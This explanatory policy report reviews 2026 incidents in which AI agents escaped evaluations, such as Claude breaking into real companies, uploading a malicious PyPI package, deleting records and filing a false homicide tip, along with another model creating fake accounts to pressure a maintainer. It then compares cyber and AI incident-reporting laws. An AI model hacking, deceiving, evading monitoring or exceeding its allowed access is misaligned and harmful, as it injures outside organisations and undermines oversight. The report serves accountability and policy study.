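Anthropic had the shortest known gap between finding an incident and telling the victims. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day, had identified three incidents by Friday, and notified the victims on Monday 27 July. It told the public on Thursday 30 July.

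All three happened in hacking exercises that involved Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company, much as in the haulage example. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

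Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third on 30 July, although it counts that organisation among those it notified on 27 July. This case and the Services Australia inbox both show that the date a notice is sent can differ from the date someone reads it.

The package also raises the question of who counts as an affected party. Anthropic wrote that it had notified PyPI and the security company, but it did not mention the owners of the other 14 systems. It may have told them, or it may have been unable to identify them.

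Irregular heard about the incident on the same Monday as the victims. A call on Friday could have prompted Irregular to check whether its other exercises had the same open connection, though Anthropic had stopped its own exercises by then.

Anthropic's first search was fast, but it relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, from January. It disclosed the break-in on 9 September, after notifying everyone affected. Whoever owned those systems had waited at least six months to be told.

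In the same September disclosure, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure because the models believed they were in a simulation. It now judged that the models had reasoned with a bias towards that belief and had behaved recklessly. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic also reported that Claude had deleted records at the company with the similar name, which it had left out of the July post.

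The deletions mattered to the victim, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's first message mentioned them. The rest of the correction mattered mainly to researchers, because a company cleaning up after a break-in needs to know what the intruder accessed or changed, and can wait for an analysis of what the intruder believed. Anthropic's notice after three days, even with a later correction, served the affected organisations better than OpenAI's after a month, because they could start changing passwords in July.

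These dates depend on Anthropic's own account of when it first knew. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen odd activity in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. The office complained that Anthropic's first reply did not address the question. Pressing for an answer is reasonable, given the early warnings at OpenAI.

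### A false murder tip and 20 visa forms

Neither of the next two cases involved a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers several less serious kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the organisations the same day.

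Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the website gave no description.

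The police said the tip, dated 18 July, went to spam and never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had overlooked the tip even though it was searching for incidents. On 9 September it reported that it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and had found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. By then the tip was more than seven weeks old. Either the scan did not include the transcript, or the scan missed it, or it ranked too low for anyone to act on.

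Anthropic rates such behaviour as much less severe than hacking, which is defensible from inside the company, but a detective might disagree. If the spam filter had let the tip through, officers could have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, and only Anthropic could have told them to stop. If a search puts the most alarming model behaviour first, people in the officers' position will be told late.

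Without the dates of detection and notice, it's impossible to say how long the State Department waited to be told about the visa applications, or whether Anthropic held anything back. Anthropic's agents submitted the incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts one in May and nineteen in August, and adds that the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. The gap between May and August suggests late detection, because a developer that had spotted the first form would probably have fixed the test before the next nineteen. The department's public response was mild, but the White House told AI companies that disclosing such behaviour was "not optional".

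Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring by the time it found the tip. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If the classifier flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would help with a repeat of the July break-ins, but it would probably not have caught the tip, because this model was meant to be on live webpages and did something there that nobody had thought to forbid.

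In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. OpenAI had taken a similar step after the Australian breaches, giving models in the affected research environments stored copies of webpages instead. Both measures reduce the number of outside organisations that need to be told, and neither depends on anyone reading the logs in time.

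### When somebody else runs the test

In two further cases, someone other than the developer was running the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

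The case was public by 9 September, when Anthropic mentioned it, left it out of its own assessment and said it planned to examine the transcripts. It is unclear when the institute noticed the behaviour or when the maintainer learned the truth, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from detecting the behaviour, tracing its source or deciding to wait. The maintainer would have found it hard to trace the fake accounts, which would have looked like pushy strangers with nothing to connect them to a government laboratory in Britain.

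The institute was the operator, held the records of the run and had the authority to stop it, so it was better placed than Anthropic to notify the affected organisations. Governments tend to think of their AI institutes as recipients of such reports, and Australia's institute received one nine days after OpenAI's email. An institute that runs powerful models on the open internet also needs a procedure for sending reports.

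Google's case had a similar division of roles. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test at an outside laboratory, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). The missing dates matter more than usual here, because the laboratory and Google could have found out at different times. The three companies may have waited for someone to read the logs, or for Google and the laboratory to agree on who should notify them. Anthropic avoided that second delay in July by contacting the victims itself. It could have put some of the blame on Irregular, which shared in the misunderstanding, but wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

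## How fast must cyber incidents be reported, and to whom?

Governments set deadlines for reporting cyberattacks years before AI agents began breaking into other people's servers. The main rules allow anything from one hour to four business days for a first report. The deadlines also run from different events, so a company can have six hours left under one rule while the reporting period under another hasn't started.

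Nearly all of these rules require the organisation whose systems, data or products were affected to report the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems in Lyon, the hospital has to report it, but the agent's developer may not have to under the same law. The rules still matter for AI incidents because they cover many of the organisations that agents might break into, and because lawmakers could learn from them when writing separate deadlines for AI companies.

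The table gives the position in late 2026. CIRCIA's deadlines do not apply yet.

| Rule | Trigger | What starts the window | Deadlines | Recipient | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | National response team or regulator | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |
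| DORA (EU finance) | Major computer incident | Classification as major, and awareness | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the update | Financial regulator | Regulators' duty of secrecy |
| GDPR (EU) | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours where feasible; people at high risk "without undue delay" | Data protection authority; people affected | None |
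| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Exploited flaw in a product, or severe incident affecting its security | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |
| CIRCIA (US) | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | Reasonable belief, or the payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA | Courts cannot use the report as evidence; limits on regulators' use |
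| SEC rule (US) | Material incident at a listed company | The company's finding that it is material | Four business days | The public | Limited shield against fraud claims over a missed filing |
| Bank rule (US) | Incident that materially disrupts a bank, or is reasonably likely to | The bank's determination | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator | Supervisory confidentiality |
| India's 2022 directions | Any of a long list of incident types | Noticing it, or hearing of it | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national response team | None in the directions |
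| China's 2025 measures | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Finding such an incident | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector authority and police, or a cyberspace office | Lighter or no penalty after proper precautions and reporting |

### Europe's four overlapping laws

NIS2, a 2022 directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The early warning needs to include little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The organisation must submit an initial assessment within 72 hours.

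The national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which usually receives the warning, also has a deadline. It should reply within 24 hours where possible and, if the organisation asks, advise on limiting the damage, which is more help than most of the other rules offer the reporter.

Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country had to write it into its own law, with a deadline of October 2024. Many were late, including Germany, whose law took effect only in December 2025. Luxembourg's comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), updated in March, still describe what its reporting tool will do "once NIS2 has been transposed".

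Banks, insurers and other financial firms report under DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. A firm must classify each incident and, if it is major, notify its regulator within four hours of classifying it. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or passes at least two other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected or the length of the outage.

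The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to all these organisations when personal data is involved. It also covers companies that handle data for others, such as cloud providers, which must tell their customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then tells the authority.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than organisations. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the platform for filing reports was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A manufacturer files each report once. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the report goes to the manufacturer's national CSIRT, ENISA and the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is on sale. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming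 available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

This law may not cover some AI incidents. ENISA describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" is known to be exploiting. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's package server before the reporting duty began. If they had done so in October, when the duty applied, JFrog would have had to decide whether an AI agent trying to cheat in a test is a malicious actor. The definition doesn't clearly require reporting in that case, but reporting would be sensible because a human attacker could use the same flaw the next day.

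### Three American rules, one of them unfinished

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The government had relied on voluntary cooperation until attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The law sets the reporting deadlines but leaves CISA to define which organisations and incidents it covers. CISA's 2024 draft rule would have covered more than 300,000 organisations.

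CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a separate programme can protect what they send from public disclosure.

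The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its rule in 2023 to inform investors. A listed company must publish the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cyber incident that would matter to them. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The attorney general can authorise a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

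The bank rule has applied since 2022 and is the simplest of the three. A bank can report by phone or email, and the regulators did not prescribe a form. The rule also requires a bank's supplier to tell each affected bank "as soon as possible" about an incident that has disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, its services for four hours or more. The supplier calls a contact the bank has chosen in advance.

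### Hours in India and China

CERT-In's six-hour rule covers service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies. Reportable incidents range from ransomware to the scanning of critical systems, and include suspicious activity affecting AI and machine-learning systems. CERT-In has since explained that organisations can send what they know within six hours and add the rest within a reasonable time. Its directions also require them to keep 180 days of logs, which may help investigators more than the deadline does.

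China's measures took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident, central government bodies have two, and other network operators have four. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. A provincial cyberspace office has one hour to report a major incident to the national regulator.

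An operator that cannot establish the cause in time may report the basic facts first. It must then file a full report within 30 days of finishing its response. These deadlines are very short for a company that is still working out how many people's data it has lost, because it has to grade the incident before it can know whether the rule applies.

### What it means to be aware

When an incident must be reported within 24 hours of awareness, somebody has to decide when the organisation became aware. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data, so it can carry out a short investigation before the reporting period begins. The EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers and similar companies use much the same test.

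In the OpenAI case, on-call responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, but the leaders in charge of detection and response still did not in early July. A regulator could plausibly date the company's awareness to when either group found out, and the choice would move a 72-hour deadline by more than a week. Using the later date would reward a company whose staff don't pass on bad news.

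The SEC and bank rules avoid part of this problem by starting the reporting period only after the company has examined the incident and found it material or seriously disruptive. This spares regulators many reports of failed logins and minor outages, but it also lets the company control when the period starts. The SEC therefore requires companies to reach their finding "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, though outsiders will rarely know whether a week of deliberation was reasonable.

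Some companies have filed the form meant for material incidents before deciding whether an incident was material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to stop doing this because investors might misread the filing.

DORA combines the two approaches. A bank has four hours to report after classifying an incident as major, but should normally report within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, so it can't gain much by classifying slowly. If it cannot tell until the third day that the incident is major, it has four hours from then. This seems the best of the designs, provided the thresholds are concrete. They mostly are for banks, which can count affected clients and hours of downtime, but nobody has an equally simple measure for an AI agent that has exceeded its limits.

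### Sending a warning before the full report

The European laws allow the first report to contain little detail. NIS2's preamble tells governments to ensure that reporting does not divert an organisation's resources from handling the incident, which is why the laws require so little in the first 24 hours. A supervisor who learns on Monday that something is wrong at a power company can check on other power companies and wait until Thursday for the attacker's network addresses.

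Staged reporting also makes mistakes in the first notice less serious, because a later notice can correct them. Under a staged rule, OpenAI would have sent Services Australia a first notice in August and could have corrected it later.

The drawback of NIS2 is that an organisation files at least three reports for each significant incident, and its CSIRT can ask for another in between. The US bank rule requires only one notice, and supervisors then phone for whatever else they need. That works for banks because each already has a supervisor who knows it well. A software company reporting to a CSIRT for the first time has no such relationship, so a fixed sequence of reports may suit it better.

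The content of a report matters at least as much as its timing. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. According to Mascellino, CISA says the better data should help it connect related incidents. The form describes activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so it is still designed for incidents that involve an attacker.

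### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

Most of these reports are confidential. A victim is more likely to be candid if its customers and competitors won't read the report, and publishing a flaw before it is fixed can invite more attacks. In exceptional circumstances, the Cyber Resilience Act lets a CSIRT delay sharing a report even with its counterparts in other countries.

The SEC's rule is the exception because investors can't act on information that only a regulator has. Critics object that it can force a company to publicise a break-in while the intruder is still inside. Criminals have noticed that the rule puts pressure on victims. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to disclose the attack.

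Public notice can reach a company that the victim does not know is involved, which matters especially for AI incidents. Hugging Face's post in July reached OpenAI this way. Hugging Face did not know which developer was involved, so it could not have sent that developer a confidential notice.

Several of the laws also require organisations to notify people affected by an incident, but mostly people who already have some connection with the organisation. Organisations covered by NIS2 must tell the users of their services, banks must tell clients whose financial interests suffer, and manufacturers must tell users of the product. If an AI agent breaks into a haulage firm that is not a user or client of the agent's developer, the firm's best chance of hearing about it under these laws is that a CSIRT receives a report and passes on the warning.

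### A breach at 02:00 on a Monday

Suppose an American bank and its German subsidiary in Frankfurt both keep customer records with a cloud supplier in Munich. An intruder enters the supplier's systems at 02:00 on Monday. By 10:00 the supplier is reasonably sure that the incident is significant, and at noon it phones both banks to say that the intruder has copied Frankfurt customers' records and disrupted services both banks rely on. The Frankfurt bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00. At 16:00 its American parent determines that its own operations face serious disruption.

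| Latest time (Frankfurt) | Who reports | Under which rule | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 19:00 | Frankfurt bank | DORA, first notice | BaFin, the German financial regulator |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Supplier | NIS2, early warning | BSI, the German cyber agency |
| Wednesday, 04:00 | American bank | 36-hour rule | Its federal bank regulator |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Supplier | NIS2, fuller notification | BSI |
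| Thursday, 12:00 | Frankfurt bank | GDPR | The data protection authority of Hesse |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Frankfurt bank | DORA, update (if it sent the first notice at 19:00 on Monday) | BaFin |
| Tuesday of the next week | American bank's listed parent company | SEC rule, if it finds the incident material on Wednesday | The public |

The Frankfurt bank may also have to tell its customers without undue delay, and final reports follow weeks later. The table omits US state breach notification laws. If CIRCIA's rule were in force and covered the American bank, a report to CISA could be due around noon on Thursday. Under the law, CISA can waive that report if another federal agency already receives a similar one and has agreed to share it. A branch in India that learned of the incident at noon on Monday would have until 18:00 to tell CERT-In, before anyone in Frankfurt had to report anything.

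None of these deadlines starts at 02:00, when the intruder got in. The weakest point is the supplier's phone call at noon, because the law doesn't give the supplier a fixed number of hours to make it. If the supplier waits until Wednesday, all the banks' deadlines fall two days later, and neither bank has broken a rule. BSI would then hear about the intrusion on Tuesday, a day before the banks whose records the intruder copied. A contract can set a firmer deadline for the call.

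### Do short deadlines help?

There is little direct evidence on whether shorter reporting deadlines help organisations contain damage sooner. A fair test would compare similar incidents under different deadlines, but most of the necessary reports are confidential, and countries that set short deadlines differ from others in many other ways.

The best-known related study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), compared American states as they adopted laws on notifying consumers of breaches. It found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average, which supports telling people when their data has leaked so they can protect themselves. The study provides little evidence on whether a 24-hour deadline is better than a 72-hour one, because most of the laws required notice without unreasonable delay rather than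 within a set number of hours.

Individual cases give somewhat stronger support for early warnings to others. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had broken into its network, and days later that they had got in through SolarWinds software updates, which thousands of other organisations had also installed. Because FireEye volunteered this information, other victims could start looking for the intruders at once. Short reporting deadlines are meant to get similarly early warnings from companies that are less willing to disclose.

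The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that reporting deadlines don't help with slow detection. If OpenAI had been required to warn the victim within 24 hours of learning about the Medicare portal break-in, its message would have arrived about four weeks earlier, but the longer wait before OpenAI found the break-in would have been the same.

A short deadline helps the victim only if someone is available to act on the report. Under NIS2 the CSIRT should reply within a day, which gives the reporter a reason to call early. Six governments, including those of France and Germany, argued in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) that reporting should be tied directly to the CSIRTs' work of helping victims. On present evidence, it is reasonable to require a brief early warning within about a day, but the case for requiring a detailed report within a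 few hours is much weaker.

### The same incident, reported several times

Organisations often complain that they must report one incident to several authorities while still trying to contain it. The Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023, run by 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a panel convened by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, heard the complaint again this year. A utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

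European lawyers and companies make a similar point. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* that the overlap adds to the stress of the hours and days after an incident. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE objects in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that mismatched timelines force companies to file premature updates.

These complaints come mostly from companies that would like fewer obligations, or from firms that advise them, and there are few good measurements of the time lost. The complaints are still believable. In the Monday example, the supplier and the two banks file six reports by Thursday evening. Lawyers and compliance staff can write most of the text, but they all need facts from the few engineers at the supplier who are trying to get the intruder out.

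The differences between the forms probably cause more trouble than their number, because staff can send the same page to four addresses in minutes but need a meeting to work out whether "significant", "major" and "material" describe the same event. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside government can check how well the rule fits those requirements until the White House releases it.

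### Europe's plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". ENISA would run the portal, which could build on the platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the portal would take reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and two other laws, with electricity and aviation to follow. A report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information.

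Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal would change how incidents are reported under NIS2, but not the duty to report them. The proposal would change the GDPR more, giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority of a breach, and requiring notice only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk.

The six governments opposed the portal in March 2026. They argued that victims trust their national CSIRTs, and that most organisations operate in only one or a few countries and would gain little from a European portal. They also warned that a central store of incident reports from 27 countries would be a target for attackers, and that a failure would affect the many countries depending on it. They suggested instead a website that tells organisations what to report and where, without collecting any reports.

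The security objection is serious, but the EU has already accepted a similar risk. Since September, manufacturers have sent details of exploited flaws, some not yet repaired, through one platform. That information is probably at least as valuable to an attacker as a bank's notice that its supplier has had a breach. The point about trust is more persuasive, since an organisation under attack needs to call somebody who speaks its language and can help.

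The governments largely got their way. Pisonero reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that by June more than a dozen countries supported a compromise with national entry points that could exchange reports. Estonia suggested that countries build a common open-source system. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a similar position. It replaces the single portal with one entry point in each country, and adds an EU information point and steps towards more uniform reports, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations on the final law could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so the existing duties and deadlines remained in place.

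Either version would help the Frankfurt bank a little. It could send its DORA and GDPR reports through one portal, and under the Commission's proposal its GDPR deadline would move from Thursday noon to Friday noon. It would still have to apply two definitions and meet separate deadlines, and its parent would still report separately in the United States. A bank with subsidiaries in Paris, Madrid and Milan would gain much more from the Commission's portal than from four national ones.

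A common form with common deadlines would save more work than a single portal. DIGITALEUROPE asks for a single template and also wants the portal to accept reports under the EU's AI Act. The Commission did not include the AI Act in its list of laws the portal would cover, so a company whose AI system caused a reportable cyber incident could still have to report it again, on a different form, to a different authority.

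## What do AI laws require a developer to report, and when?

The cyber rules mostly require a report from the organisation whose systems an intruder has entered, while newer laws in the EU and three American states require one from the company that built the AI. The newer laws' fixed deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but their definitions of a reportable incident matter more, because no deadline applies to an incident that falls outside them.

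According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped, although the White House has told companies that it expects disclosure. The binding reporting duties in the US therefore come from state law.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
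| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | "Serious incident", including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | August 2025, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
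| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

### Europe's duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the models that frontier developers build. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

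The Act gives no number of days for this duty. It defines a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products that put a model to some use, but not for models themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, and never adapted the definition.

Under that definition, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

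- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Most of what AI agents did in 2026 does not clearly fit anything on that list. An agent that copies a company's private code injures nobody, and LawAI notes that "property", at least for AI systems, seems to mean physical objects. Disruption must also be "irreversible", so if an agent shut down a power company's control room for six hours and engineers then restored everything, the developer could argue that the disruption did not qualify.

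The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines stating that serious incidents also include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but they matter because the Commission alone enforces these rules.

### The Code's two, five, ten and fifteen days

The fixed deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. The Code allows different times for the first report, depending on the harm:

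- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Reporting a break-in is more urgent than reporting a death, probably in part because a break-in can spread to other organisations while the report is being written, whereas it can take longer to connect a death with something a model did.

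The Code's reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the incident is first detected. This distinction makes no difference for most of the 2026 incidents, because the developers found them in their own logs. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the developer doesn't need proof, only reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

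For general-purpose models, the two-day and five-day limits appear only in the Code of Practice, though BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as the Act's own. A developer that never signed the Code must report "without undue delay" and can argue about what that means.

The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this may not hold in practice. That caution is reasonable, because a good report on a break-in would describe the safeguards that failed, and the office that receives the report also enforces the duty to have them.

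### Article 73 and its postponed start

Article 73 covers AI systems whose uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or controlling the safety of a machine. The company that provides the system must report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the company establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due at most 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights.

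The link between an AI system and the harm can be indirect. The Commission's draft guidance counts both harm that would not have happened without the system and harm that follows as a secondary effect (DLA Piper, 2025). If a hospital's system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the doctor's involvement doesn't exempt the provider from reporting.

Realistically, Article 73 will have little effect until December 2027, because it depends on the law treating some systems as high-risk. The EU used the AI part of the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk rules, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its own start date still seems to be August 2026, as given in Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act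 Serious Incident Guidance*.

For some high-risk systems, Article 73 also reduces the double reporting that companies complain about. A provider that already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law must report under Article 73 only breaches of fundamental rights.

None of this would apply to an escaped test agent, even after 2027, because the Act does not class a developer's hacking test as a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not cover incidents under Article 55.

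### What California counts as critical

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Unlike the AI Act, it refers openly to models that a company uses only internally. It requires a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

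1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

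A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Under these definitions, SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign state stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt. It also would not require one if an agent wiped a haulage firm's servers or did $900 million of damage to a whole industry, unless the developer could also show the kind of deception described in the fourth definition. The law only encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

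The legislature used broader wording in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. There, stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to damage to or loss of property, even if the model is not above the threshold.

The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it looks. If such an incident creates an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been harmed already. If an agent took over the pumps at a water plant and had not yet hurt anyone, a sensible company would call the authorities at once. SB 53 would probably not require it to, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

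A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can add information later but doesn't have to. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

### Seventy-two hours in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York also asks for the same four pieces of information as California, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guides.

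New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill, in June 2025. It listed a model acting without a user's request as one kind of reportable incident, provided the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

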